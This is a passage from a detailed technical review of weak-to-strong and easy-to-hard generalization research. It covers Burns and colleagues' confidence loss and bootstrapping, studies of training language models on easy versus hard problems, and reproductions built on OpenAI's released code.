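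In the chess task, models read the moves leading up to a puzzle position and had to produce the best next move. They had seen chess games in pretraining, but the moves people play aren't always the best ones. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when the supervisor was closer to the student in size. But with any given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, the reverse of the trend on language tasks. Some students trained on labels from very weak supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same model did without fine-tuning.

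The third task was reward modeling, using the human preference data behind ChatGPT's own reward models. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor wasn't much smaller than the student. The accuracies Burns and colleagues plotted all lie between about 60% and 72%, so a tenth of the gap was roughly one percentage point at most.

This result is the most relevant to how developers train assistants, and it led Burns and colleagues to conclude that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models. But it rests on a single dataset, and they didn't train an assistant with the resulting reward models. OpenAI released code for the design, but the preference data are proprietary, so outside groups can't repeat this part exactly.

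### Would a prompt do as well?

At the preview talk, an audience member asked whether the strong model would do better if it ignored the weak supervision. The objection is serious because if a simple prompt brings out everything the model knows, a high PGR shows only that the task was easy to elicit, and the weak labels deserve little credit.

Burns answered that prompting was competitive for the very largest models but not for smaller ones. The paper's tests on seven of the language tasks support this. With five correctly labeled examples in the prompt, the largest models did about as well on many tasks as models fine-tuned on correct labels. When the weak supervisor labeled the five examples, prompting the largest models matched or beat naive weak-to-strong fine-tuning, but fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally did better than prompting.

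The objection therefore has some force against the headline results, which used GPT-4 as the student. Burns and colleagues suspected that prompting benefited from their choice of tasks, since the pretraining data probably contained many similar questions, and that it would help less with abilities a model had never seen people demonstrate. They did not test this, but in a small test with image models that had not previously trained on any labels, they found that weakly supervised students could still outperform their supervisor.

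### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues tried several ways to improve on the naive method. Three of them worked well somewhere, and none worked everywhere.

| Method | Language tasks | Chess puzzles | Reward modeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence loss | Large gains for wide gaps | No result reported | Didn't work |
| Bootstrapping | Small gains | Large gains for wide gaps | No gain |
| Generative fine-tuning | No result reported | No result reported | PGR up by about 10 to 20 points |

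The confidence loss changes what the student trains on. In naive training, the student loses marks whenever it departs from the weak label. The confidence loss also rewards it for being sure of its own answer, even where that answer contradicts the label. For a yes-or-no task, the formula is:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f, w) + α · CE(f, s)

Here f is the student's probability that the answer is yes, w is the supervisor's, and s is f rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far a prediction is from its target, and α is the weight given to s. The formula is equivalent to training the student on the blended label (1 − α) · w + α · s.

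Suppose the supervisor puts the probability of yes at 30%, the student puts it at 80%, and α is 0.75. The student's answer rounds up to 1, so the blended label is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 82.5%. That is close to the student's own estimate, whereas naive training would have pulled the student toward 30%. The arithmetic is the same when the student is wrong, so the method relies on a strong model's confident disagreements with a weak supervisor usually being correct.

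Two details keep the student from simply reinforcing its first guesses. Burns and colleagues raised α gradually from zero over the first fifth of training, to a maximum of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. They also set the cutoff for rounding so that exactly half of each batch counted as yes. Without such a rule, a student could become perfectly confident by giving the same answer to everything. The rule made little difference on most datasets but a significant difference on a few. It relies on knowing in advance how common each answer is, and it is practical only when there are few possible answers.

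With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. On the example task in Burns's talk, a supervisor with just over 60% accuracy produced a student with over 80%. OpenAI reported that a GPT-4 trained this way on the labels of a GPT-2-level model typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

The gains were concentrated in these extreme pairings. The method improved results on about three quarters of the language datasets. It did slightly worse than naive training for smaller students, and it helped little when supervisor and student were close in size. It could also lower accuracy on datasets where larger models do worse even with correct labels. Burns and colleagues wrote in their announcement that the method still didn't work on ChatGPT preference data.

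The dependence on size affected everyone who later used the method without access to GPT-4. EleutherAI, a research group that works with openly available models, used a supervisor with half a billion parameters and a student with 8 billion. It estimated that this pair would fall in a region of the original curves where the confidence loss had little effect. A weak result at that scale therefore neither contradicts nor confirms the 2023 finding.

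### Bootstrapping

On chess puzzles, students did reasonably well with a supervisor close to their own size and badly with a much smaller one. Burns and colleagues therefore tried bootstrapping, in which the weakest model labels data for a slightly larger one, which then labels data for a larger one still, and so on up to the strongest student. They used two intermediate models and gave each step 50,000 new puzzles.

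An invented example shows why this might help. Suppose the weakest model solves 20% of puzzles, and three larger models would solve 40%, 60% and 80% if trained on correct answers. If the weakest model supervises the largest directly and this recovers 5% of the gap, the largest model reaches 23%. If each model instead supervises the next largest and each step recovers 40% of the gap, the three models reach 28%, 41% and 56%. The example assumes that a supervisor trained on weak labels is as useful to the next model as one trained on correct labels, which may be too optimistic.

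On chess, bootstrapping improved PGR, especially for the largest students. Accuracy kept rising as the student grew, whereas with the naive method it had leveled off. In early tests, however, bootstrapping gave only small gains on language tasks and none on reward modeling. Burns and colleagues conjectured that it helped more on chess because PGR there fell as the gap between supervisor and student widened, so dividing the gap into smaller steps could raise PGR. On the other two tasks, PGR held steady or rose as the gap widened.

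This explanation suggests checking whether PGR falls with distance before building a chain of models. If it doesn't, the chain is probably not worth building. This rule is still a guess because it rests on only three kinds of task.

### Generative fine-tuning

For reward modeling, Burns and colleagues tried to make the relevant concept more salient in the student's internal representations. A pretrained model may not already represent which of two assistant replies is better. Earlier research had found that a model trained only to predict the text of online reviews comes to represent their sentiment clearly, without any labels marking reviews as positive or negative.

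They applied the same idea to the ChatGPT conversations. Before the weak-to-strong step, they trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and replies, without using the human ratings. They included every reply, even those people had ranked last, so the extra training shouldn't have revealed which replies people preferred.

The extra step raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points. It also made the model better when trained on correct labels, so the researchers gave the strong ceiling the same extra step before comparing. Otherwise, part of a general improvement would have looked like better weak-to-strong generalization. They acknowledged that some of the replies may have come from people or from stronger models, so the student could have learned from examples of better work than its supervisor could produce.

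Another experiment gives some support to the salience idea. On a subset of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict correct answers from the strong model's internal activations. The probe reached 72% accuracy on average, compared with 82% for fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels. When they first fine-tuned the model on weak labels and then trained the probe on correct ones, the probe reached 78%, noticeably better than the weakly trained student's own answers. Training on flawed labels had apparently made the right answer easier to find in the model's activations, even when the model didn't give it. This isn't a usable method as it stands, because the probe needs correct labels.

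Many standard techniques brought no improvement. These included stronger weight decay and dropout, which are commonly used to reduce overfitting, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which limits how much fine-tuning can change a model. Training only on the labels the supervisor was most confident about helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but stopped helping once they were 70 to 80% accurate. Burns and colleagues describe these trials as preliminary and say that better tuning might change the results. Guo and Yang later had more success with a related filter. They gave the supervisor the same question in several forms and kept the labels on which its answers agreed.

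### Overfitting to weak labels

Ordinarily, a model overfits when it memorizes particular training examples and does worse on new ones. A student trained on weak labels can also learn its supervisor's habits so well that it predicts how the supervisor would answer questions neither has seen before. It then does well on new examples labeled by the supervisor, but it repeats the supervisor's mistakes. Given unlimited data, a student that fits weak labels exactly would match its supervisor everywhere and have a PGR of zero. Weak-to-strong generalization therefore depends on the student not fitting the weak labels exactly.

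Burns and colleagues saw this happen during training. When supervisor and student were close in ability, the student's true accuracy usually rose throughout. When the gap was wide, accuracy often rose at first and then began to fall well before the student had seen all the training data once, so the student could not yet have memorized repeated examples.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" compared stopping points to measure how much PGR the student lost by training too long on weak labels. The cheating version used correct labels to stop training when the student performed best. On language tasks, this gave a PGR about 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, and about 10 points higher than the legitimate alternative of stopping when the student best matches weak labels on a separate set of examples. For reward modeling, cheating added about 5 points over training to the end. Combined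 with generative fine-tuning, it raised reward modeling PGR to between 30% and 40%, which would be comparable to the results on the other two tasks.

The cheating figures show how much a better stopping rule could gain, though they aren't achievable results and are slightly overstated because the best moment is chosen from a noisy curve. The confidence loss already captures a good part of that gain. For wide gaps on language tasks, stopping with correct labels beat stopping with weak labels by 15 points under naive training, but by only about 5 points with the confidence loss.

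Two papers from 2025 took up the problem. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* derives mathematical bounds on the student's error and concludes that the strong model should not be trained too much on weak labels. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* proposes a two-stage training method and reports that the first stage alone does significantly better than conventional weak-to-strong training.

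### Which errors the student copies

A more direct measure of copying is how often the student and supervisor give the same answer. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions. A perfect student would agree with it on exactly those 70, so if the two agree on 80, they must share at least 10 mistakes. In the naive experiments, agreement was consistently high and often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy, so students were copying some of the errors. The confidence loss reduced agreement, mostly on questions the supervisor had got wrong. In a handful of cases, the student agreed with the correct answers more often than with the weak labels it had trained on.

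Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, even though a larger model has more capacity to fit any pattern. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have trouble fitting the mistakes of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data. If so, the good results on language tasks depend partly on the kind of mistakes that small models make.

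The researchers tested this by simulating supervisors with the same accuracy but different errors. In one experiment, each supervisor was a simple classifier that used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could imitate it exactly. The student then did little better than the supervisor. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the classifier's, the student was far more accurate than the labels it was trained on. Random errors have no pattern to learn, so with enough data they largely cancel out.

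In the most extreme version, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every prompt giving the supervisor's answer, so the student could trivially copy it. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 under naive training and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss, although the loss still produced a real gain on several tasks.

A supervisor's accuracy is therefore little help in predicting how well a student will generalize from its labels unless we also know how easily the student can predict the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues think their experiments likely differ in this respect from people supervising superhuman models, because those models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say.

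## Easy-to-hard generalization: training on easy problems, testing on hard ones

In easy-to-hard experiments, researchers train a model only on easy problems with correct labels, rather than on a weak supervisor's error-prone labels. They then test it on hard problems and compare it with a copy of the model trained on correctly labeled hard problems. This copy serves the same purpose as the strong ceiling in weak-to-strong experiments.

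The model has no errors to imitate, but it can still learn a rule that works only on easy problems. Suppose every easy word problem contains two numbers and asks for their sum. A model might learn to add every number in the problem, and then fail on a harder problem that mentions an irrelevant price. Weak labels on hard problems would give the model some evidence against this rule, even if a third of them were wrong, but easy labels give none. Researchers have since built datasets with misleading features to test for this problem.

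### Easy examples nearly match hard ones

The first broad test with large language models came from Hase and colleagues. Their metric, Supervision Gap Recovered (SGR), takes the untrained model's score as its baseline and measures every score on hard questions:

SGR = (easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised)

"Easy" and "hard" refer to the training examples, and an SGR of 1 means that the easy ones were as useful as the hard ones.

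They used four question-answering datasets: ARC (grade-school science), part of MMLU (high-school and college science and math), StrategyQA (trivia that requires combining several facts) and GSM8K (grade-school math word problems). They measured difficulty in seven ways, though not every dataset had all seven. Six were human measures: grade level, expert rating, the kind of thinking required, question length, answer length and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh was how poorly a group of models with about 7 billion parameters predicted the correct answer.

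Hase and colleagues got their main results from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, using three training methods: in-context learning, a linear probe, and QLoRA, a memory-saving form of fine-tuning. The first two leave the model itself unchanged. In-context learning used up to ten solved examples, placed in the prompt, while the probe and QLoRA normally used 160.

SGR was usually between 70% and 100%. With in-context learning it was at least 96% on ARC and MMLU, 79% on GSM8K and 72% on StrategyQA. But the 95% intervals are wide, at ±59 percentage points for MMLU and ±93 for StrategyQA, and neither result is significant at the 5% level. As with PGR, the ratio is unstable when the gap is small. Ten examples raised Llama 2's accuracy across all MMLU questions only from 48% to 57%, and just 603 of the test questions were hard.

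The gap was wide on GSM8K, where solved examples raised accuracy from 5% to 56%. Some of this gain probably came from showing the model how to lay out a solution, which easy examples do as well as hard ones. Hase and colleagues checked for this effect on MMLU and StrategyQA by using trivially simple examples in the right format. Accuracy still depended on the examples' difficulty, so format didn't explain everything there. They concluded that easy examples elicit knowledge the model already has, largely regardless of how difficult that knowledge is.

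Transfer weakened as the gap in difficulty grew. For college questions, SGR with in-context learning was close to 100% when the examples came from high school, 74% when they came from eighth grade and 57% when they came from third grade. Transfer didn't weaken as models got larger. On MMLU, SGR stayed near 100% for Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Hase and colleagues couldn't rule out that the models had seen some test questions in pretraining. If they had, the easy examples might only have prompted them to recall memorized answers.

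### The price of hard labels

These comparisons give both models the same number of examples, all correctly labeled. In practice, labels for hard problems cost more and contain more errors. Hase and colleagues cite evidence that people who have or are pursuing physics PhDs can get up to 40% of sufficiently specialized questions wrong.

They therefore ran two further tests with linear probes. In the first, they assumed that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one, so the same budget buys 40 easy examples or 20 hard ones. Training on the easy examples gave better accuracy on hard questions more often than not. In the second, they made hard labels wrong twice as often as easy ones. On MMLU, easy examples worked better once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong.

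This is a good argument for collecting easy labels in specialized fields today. It matters less for superhuman AI, where hard labels may be unobtainable and the important measure is how well training on easy problems works in absolute terms.

### Reward models on harder problems

Sun and colleagues tested a harder kind of task, in which the model has to write out a solution. They used MATH, a dataset of competition problems graded from level 1 to 5. They provided solutions for levels 1 to 3 but only the questions for levels 4 and 5.

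Models fine-tuned on the easy solutions did nearly as well as those fine-tuned on all levels. The largest difference with single answers was 3.2 points (32.2% against 35.4%), and the other three were 0.8 to 1.4 points. But these scores cover the whole test, and about half of its problems are easy.

Sun and colleagues expected evaluation to transfer better than generation, because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. They trained reward models on the easy problems to judge either each step of a solution or its final answer. They then had a generator write many solutions to each test problem and took a vote weighted by the solutions' reward scores. The weighted vote beat a simple majority vote, and its advantage was larger on hard problems than on easy ones. They concluded that evaluators generalize from easy to hard better than generators do. The result shows that an evaluator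 trained on easy problems remains useful on hard ones, but it is only indirect evidence about whether evaluators or generators transfer better.

The results for coding were similar. A 34-billion-parameter model trained on introductory problems fully solved 6.0% of interview-level problems with one attempt, and 10.7% when an evaluator also trained on introductory problems picked the best of 16 attempts. On competition problems, using the evaluator raised the share fully solved from 1 in 100 to 3 in 100.

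Sun and colleagues' reinforcement learning gains were mostly on easy problems, which makes their overall result less impressive. Using human supervision only on easy problems, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to 34.0% on the MATH test, compared with 33.0% for the best earlier model trained on all levels. Relative to their own starting model, accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8% on easy problems but only from 14.9% to 16.0% on hard ones, which is about three more problems out of roughly 260. With a different training algorithm, accuracy on hard problems was 10.7% when the evaluator scored attempts at hard questions, against 16.0% when training used easy questions alone.

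### Ten levels of difficulty

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, challenged these optimistic findings. They rated difficulty by which questions models actually get wrong, using public results from more than 4,000 models on each of six datasets. To turn the results into ratings they used item response theory, a method from educational testing. Its one-parameter version is:

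P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is the model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is about 73% if ability exceeds difficulty by 1, and about 27% if it falls short by 1. A fitting procedure finds the abilities and difficulties that best explain all the right and wrong answers. The resulting difficulty ranking hardly changed when Kordi and colleagues used only a quarter of the models.

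The researchers divided each dataset into ten equal bins, from easiest to hardest. They fine-tuned seven instruction-tuned models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine. Instruction-tuned models have already been trained to follow requests, so they can answer questions without examples.

Training helped most on bins of similar difficulty. As the gap in difficulty grew, the gains shrank and accuracy often fell below that of the original model. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, a model trained on the easiest bin improved on nearby bins but declined on the harder half. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, training on the hardest questions made models worse at easy ones. ARC, by contrast, showed almost no change in any direction, while GSM8K showed moderate transfer in Qwen models and hardly any in Llama models.

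### Claims that answer different questions

Kordi and colleagues compare their result with five earlier ones, three of which also concern harder training data. *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems if They Can Solve Harder Ones?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed that models sometimes solve a hard problem but fail an easier version of it, and that training on hard data reduced this inconsistency more than training on easy data. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) assembled six datasets with numerical difficulty scores. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (Pikus, Tiwari and Ye, 2025) compared easy and hard examples in reinforcement learning.

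| Study | Claim, as Kordi and colleagues summarize it | Difficult for whom | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | Easy data is almost as good as hard data for hard tests | People and models | Fine-tuning, in-context learning, probes |
| Sun and colleagues | Training only on easy tasks can beat training on all tasks | People | Reinforcement learning |
| Yang and colleagues | Hard data improves consistency more than easy data | People | Fine-tuning, in-context learning |
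| Pikus and colleagues | The hardest data works best | Models | Reinforcement learning |
| Ding and colleagues | Training transfers to similar difficulties, less so as training data gets harder | People and models | Fine-tuning |
| Kordi and colleagues | Easy or hard data alone fails to transfer to other levels | Models | Fine-tuning |

Some of these claims are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. Hase and colleagues asked whether easy examples are as good as hard ones for training, whereas Kordi and colleagues asked whether training at one difficulty level improves a model at another. Suppose a model scores 70% on hard questions before any training, and 67% after training on either easy or hard examples. Kordi and colleagues would count this as a failure to generalize, but Hase and colleagues' SGR would be (−3)/(−3) = 1, a perfect score.

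SGR can't be computed for Kordi and colleagues' experiment because they didn't test any model on the bin it was trained on. They had only one set of questions per bin, so such a test would have measured memorization. The closest available substitute for a ceiling is a model trained on the neighboring bin. Their results on MATH also don't directly contradict Sun and colleagues'. Kordi and colleagues used only level 5 problems, so even their easiest bin would have counted as hard in Sun and colleagues' experiment.

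### Difficult for people or for models

Kordi and colleagues suspect that human ratings are one source of the conflict. If the questions people find hard aren't especially hard for models, good transfer from a human-rated "easy" set to a human-rated "hard" set is unsurprising. In their data, most human measures correlated weakly with model difficulty, and some correlated negatively. A third-grade question about pushing a rolling ball in the direction it is already moving fell in the hardest bin, while a college question about classifying an enzyme fell in the easiest.

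The earlier results give this some support. The number of reasoning steps in GSM8K is among the human measures that best match model difficulty, with a correlation of 0.49, and GSM8K was one of the two datasets where Hase and colleagues found weaker transfer. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 2's accuracy fell as questions got harder on the main human measures, and SGR stayed high when Hase and colleagues used their model-based measure instead.

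Later studies agree that difficulty for people differs from difficulty for models, but they disagree on how much. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) used results from 10,000 human solvers per spelling puzzle, and found correlations of 0.28 to 0.42 between human difficulty and the rate at which models missed answers. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that models' estimates of how hard exam questions were for people agreed more with one another than with the human results.

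*LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) found that, across 60 models, a linear probe could predict human-rated difficulty from the internal activations much more reliably than difficulty derived from models' own performance. A model's activations may therefore track how hard people find a problem even if its errors follow another pattern. However, the difference may be partly due to the datasets. At least in the part of the study that followed a model through training, the human ratings were for competition problems and the model-derived ones were for grade-school problems.

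Model-based difficulty ratings are more useful for choosing training data, but human difficulty matters more for oversight because it determines which labels people can supply. If a problem is hard for people but easy for the model, a few easy examples may be enough to elicit the answer. Kordi and colleagues' results give reason for caution about problems that are hard for both.

Their other explanation is that ten bins reveal a decline that two or three broad groups hide. This is plausible, and Hase and colleagues' own results do decline as the training examples go from high school to third grade. But finer bins alone don't explain why training did harm. Training on even third-grade examples recovered more than half of the gap for college questions, whereas training on distant bins often made Kordi and colleagues' models worse.

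### The starting model and the amount of data

The harm more likely comes from the starting model. Hase and colleagues mostly used base models, which had only been through pretraining and had a lot to gain from a few examples. An instruction-tuned model already answers questions competently, so narrow fine-tuning has less ability left to elicit and more to damage. Kordi and colleagues saw such damage on MATH, where fine-tuning on the dataset's own solutions made every model significantly worse, so they had to replace those solutions with correct ones sampled from models of the same families. They didn't do this for the other five datasets, so some of the losses there may come from the style of the answers rather than the difficulty of the questions.

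The amount of data matters too. In *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two math models on seven ranges of difficulty, with 1,000 to 128,000 examples from each. The best difficulty was usually somewhere in the middle. It rose with the number of examples, and a stronger model could benefit from harder data.

They explain this with a bound on how much worse a model does on the test than on its training examples. Leaving out constants and a small remainder, it is:

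extra error ≤ √(K / n) + D

K measures how far training moves the model from its starting point, n is the number of examples, and D is the difference between the training problems and the test problems. Easy training data leaves D large when the test is hard. Hard data reduces D but may require a bigger change to the model, which raises K. Four times as many examples halve the first term but don't change D, so hard data becomes more attractive as n grows. Liu and colleagues support their interpretation that hard data raises K with experiments on synthetic arithmetic problems, but the mathematics doesn't prove it.

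In those experiments, models trained on easy problems improved on easy tests and got worse on hard ones. Models trained on a small number of very hard problems got worse at every level. This looks a lot like Kordi and colleagues' result, where most bins held only about 75 to 530 examples. It also fits Hase and colleagues' finding that easy examples worked well, normally with 160 at most. But these training sets are smaller than the smallest that Liu and colleagues tested on real data. Liu and colleagues also rated difficulty by solution length, which suits math better than other subjects. In Kordi and colleagues' data, answer length correlated with model difficulty at 0.56 on MATH and −0.28 on MMLU-Pro.

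### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The training method matters even when the problems stay the same. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) compared several methods on tasks such as planning, where a model might train on three-step problems and be tested on five-step ones. Training on easy problems improved results on hard ones with every method except plain supervised fine-tuning, which Kordi and colleagues used. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, worked best.

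In GRPO, the model writes a group of solutions to each problem, and training favors those that score above the group's average. If all the solutions are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from them. With groups of eight, a problem the model solves half the time produces both right and wrong solutions in 99% of groups, compared with 34% for a problem it solves 95% of the time and 8% for one it solves 1% of the time.

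This arithmetic explains much of the dispute over hard data in reinforcement learning. Pikus and colleagues trained models on the 10% of GSM8K problems that each model failed most often. Qwen3-14B gained 39 points, compared with 8 points from the easiest 10%. These were grade-school problems, so a capable model could solve even the hard ones some of the time, and it soon stopped getting the easy ones wrong. Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model, gained 40 points from the hardest problems and 37 from the easiest. Pikus and colleagues also report that training improved results on a much harder competition only when the examples were hard, but that test had 15 questions and the improvement amounts to one more correct answer.

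Weaker models on harder problems gave the opposite result. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Training on levels 1 to 3 of MATH matched or beat training on all five levels, with about 45% of the steps. Even on level 5 problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 14.9% after training on the easy set and 12.5% after training on the full set. Training on a random sample of all levels, the same size as the easy set, did worse than training on the full set, so the smaller amount of data doesn't explain the result. Both results fit the observation, cited in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026), that reinforcement learning works best on problems a model can solve only some of the time.

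The choice of metric can also reverse the result. Yadav and colleagues scored one answer per problem. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave a 3-billion-parameter model 128 attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. Training on easy problems lowered this score by 1.8 to 4.7 points on all three math tests, while training on hard problems changed it by about a point or less. Training on hard problems steadily increased how many of the original model's unsolved problems the model could solve, but long training made it lose the ability to solve easier ones. Training on easy problems may thus make a model more reliable while reducing the range of problems it can solve at all.

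The label "hard" is unreliable when it rests on a few attempts. Pikus and colleagues rated the difficulty of each GSM8K problem from five attempts, but a model that solves a problem 30% of the time has about a 17% chance of failing all five. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reported hard problems that models sometimes solve but never improve on. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found that the set of such problems was much less stable than the name "unlearnable" suggests, and that models did improve on them, at about a third of the usual rate.

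Most of this later work assumes that someone has correct answers to the hard problems, since reinforcement learning needs them to compute rewards. Overseers who lack those answers can't train on hard problems this way, even if it might be useful. They can train on easy problems alone, as Yadav and colleagues did with some success, or use an evaluator trained on easy problems to score attempts at hard ones.

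## Shared code, common tasks and independent reproductions

The easy-to-hard studies are hard to reconcile partly because each group built its own setup. Weak-to-strong research had a shared starting point because Burns and colleagues released code with their paper. Other groups have since built on that code, and many have kept its default settings.

### What OpenAI released

The released code re-implements the experiment for yes-or-no tasks and is not the code behind the published results. The developers warn that they haven't tested it well and that its settings differ from the paper's, but say that in their experience it gives qualitatively similar results with large gaps in model size and several random seeds. Because running it can take some effort, *Getting started with AI alignment research*, a guide for beginners, gives detailed instructions.

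OpenAI kept the GPT-4 family private. The code instead supports four sizes of GPT-2 and four Qwen models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. It comes with five datasets: BoolQ (questions about a passage), SciQ (science questions), CosmosQA (reading comprehension), Amazon Polarity (product reviews) and HH (human preferences between assistant replies, collected by Anthropic). Only the first three are among the paper's 22 language datasets, and the code leaves out the paper's chess task.

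HH is the closest public substitute for OpenAI's proprietary reward-modeling data, but the released code uses it for a different task. In the paper, a reward model scores two replies to the same message and is right if the preferred reply gets the higher score. In the released code, the model sees a single conversation and predicts whether people preferred or rejected it. This prediction doesn't always have a sensible answer, because people might prefer a mediocre reply to a bad one but reject it when the alternative is good. A poor result on this task is therefore little evidence about the original reward-modeling result.

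Outside groups also can't compare their results on individual language datasets with the original ones, because Burns and colleagues replaced the dataset names in their plots with randomly ordered numbers for confidentiality. A group that gets a strange result on BoolQ, for example, can't tell which of the original curves is for BoolQ.

Unlike the paper's language experiments, the released code also can't stop training early by default, because it evaluates the student only after training ends. The paper decided when to stop based on agreement with the weak labels, and in its own comparisons, stopping early raised PGR by about 5 percentage points.

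The one experiment that uses only public models and data shows how much such details can matter. AlexNet, an old image classifier, supervises a classifier built on a stronger vision model. For the larger of two students, the paper reports accuracies of 56.6% for the supervisor, 64.2% for the student and 74.9% for the ceiling, a PGR of 41.5%. The results published with the code are 56.6%, 66.6% and 74.0%, which gives a PGR of about 57%. The same team got PGRs about 16 percentage points apart using the same models and images. According to the code's instructions, results may vary because of randomness.

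### EleutherAI's reproduction

In 2024, EleutherAI tested the design with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. It used the original paper's 22 language datasets plus two more, and included SciQ both with and without supporting evidence, for a total of 25. EleutherAI based its code partly on OpenAI's, so the reproduction isn't fully independent. But it used different models, fine-tuned them with LoRA, and computed PGR from a different score.

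That score is ROC AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen "yes" item a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" item. A model that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. On OpenBookQA and three datasets from the ETHICS collection, the supervisor, student and ceiling all scored above 0.999, which left no gap to recover. Such scores are surprising for a model with half a billion parameters, since Guo and Yang found that much larger models reached only about 90% accuracy on another part of ETHICS, even with correct labels. Perhaps the way the questions were presented gave the answers away.

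PGR was above zero on all 21 remaining datasets. This is good evidence that the basic effect doesn't depend on GPT-4's architecture or training data. But Guo and Yang found negative PGRs in their experiments, so the effect isn't universal. EleutherAI's students trained with the confidence loss unless stated otherwise, so the 21-dataset result isn't strictly a test of the naive method.

When EleutherAI compared the two methods directly, the confidence loss beat plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets. A paired t-test, based on the average difference, gave p = .135, and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, based on the differences ranked by size, gave p = .079. Both tests were one-sided, and neither reached the usual threshold of .05. Counting only wins gives a stronger result, since the confidence loss would win on 16 or more datasets about 1.3% of the time if each were a coin toss. This gap suggests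 that the confidence loss did worse by a relatively large margin on some of the other five datasets. The method may help a little on most datasets of this kind and do more harm on a few.

EleutherAI had a reason to expect little effect with models this small, based on where its pair would fall on the original curves. To work this out, it guessed that GPT-4 had about 2 trillion parameters and assumed that training data grows in proportion to model size. Training compute then grows with the square of model size:

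compute ∝ parameters × data ∝ parameters²

On these assumptions, the student used about 1/62,500 of GPT-4's compute and only 256 times its supervisor's. By contrast, compute varied by a factor of about ten million across the original models. These estimates are rough, because GPT-4's size is a guess and developers often train small models on far more data than this rule implies.

EleutherAI also tried several other ways to make the student rely more on what it already knew:

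- It had the trained student relabel its own training data, trained a fresh copy on the new labels, and then repeated the process. Performance didn't consistently improve.
- It tried two other training losses. One penalized the student for being unsure, and the other trained it only on examples it was unsure about. Neither was convincingly better than plain training.
- It fitted simple classifiers to Llama's internal activations. It used them to answer the test questions directly, to replace the weak labels, or to filter out examples where the classifier strongly disagreed with the label. These methods sometimes beat ordinary weak-to-strong training but did badly on many datasets.

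EleutherAI suggests that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. The failures could equally mean that these methods weren't good enough. In Anthropic's later experiment, better methods recovered most of the gap for another pair of small models, though on a different task. EleutherAI also cautions that its negative results may not carry over to larger models.

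### Who built on which code

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) followed EleutherAI's setup in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* to study whether students gain more from supervisors whose mistakes differ from their own. They combined four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion on 15 of the original language tasks. They trained every student with the confidence loss, even though EleutherAI had found only weak evidence that it helped at this scale.

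Several other groups built directly on OpenAI's release. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* used its code and default settings. All three of the paper's models (GPT-2, Qwen-1.8B and Qwen-14B) were already listed in the code, although the paper appeared in November 2025. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reused most of the code with Qwen-7B as the student. Its main change was to try 28 small models as supervisors, which shows much more clearly how the choice of supervisor matters. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) used the code's default batch size, learning rates and number of training passes for its classification tasks.

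OpenAI's code includes a comment that those learning rates are "not particularly tuned". They may well be good enough, but agreement between papers that share them is weaker evidence than agreement between papers that chose their own. A method that looks better than naive training might only be making up for a poor learning rate.

*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) used four of the five datasets but trained only a small classifier on top of each GPT-2 model, leaving the model itself unchanged. This is one reason its accuracies were lower than the original ones. The student had a lower test loss than its supervisor on all four datasets, although loss can fall without accuracy rising. The paper reports that accuracy held steady or rose on every dataset except BoolQ.

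| Setup | Supervisor and student | Tasks | Score behind PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues, paper | GPT-4 family | 22 yes-or-no datasets, chess, reward modeling | Accuracy |
| Burns and colleagues, code | GPT-2 and Qwen models | 5 yes-or-no datasets, one image task | Accuracy |
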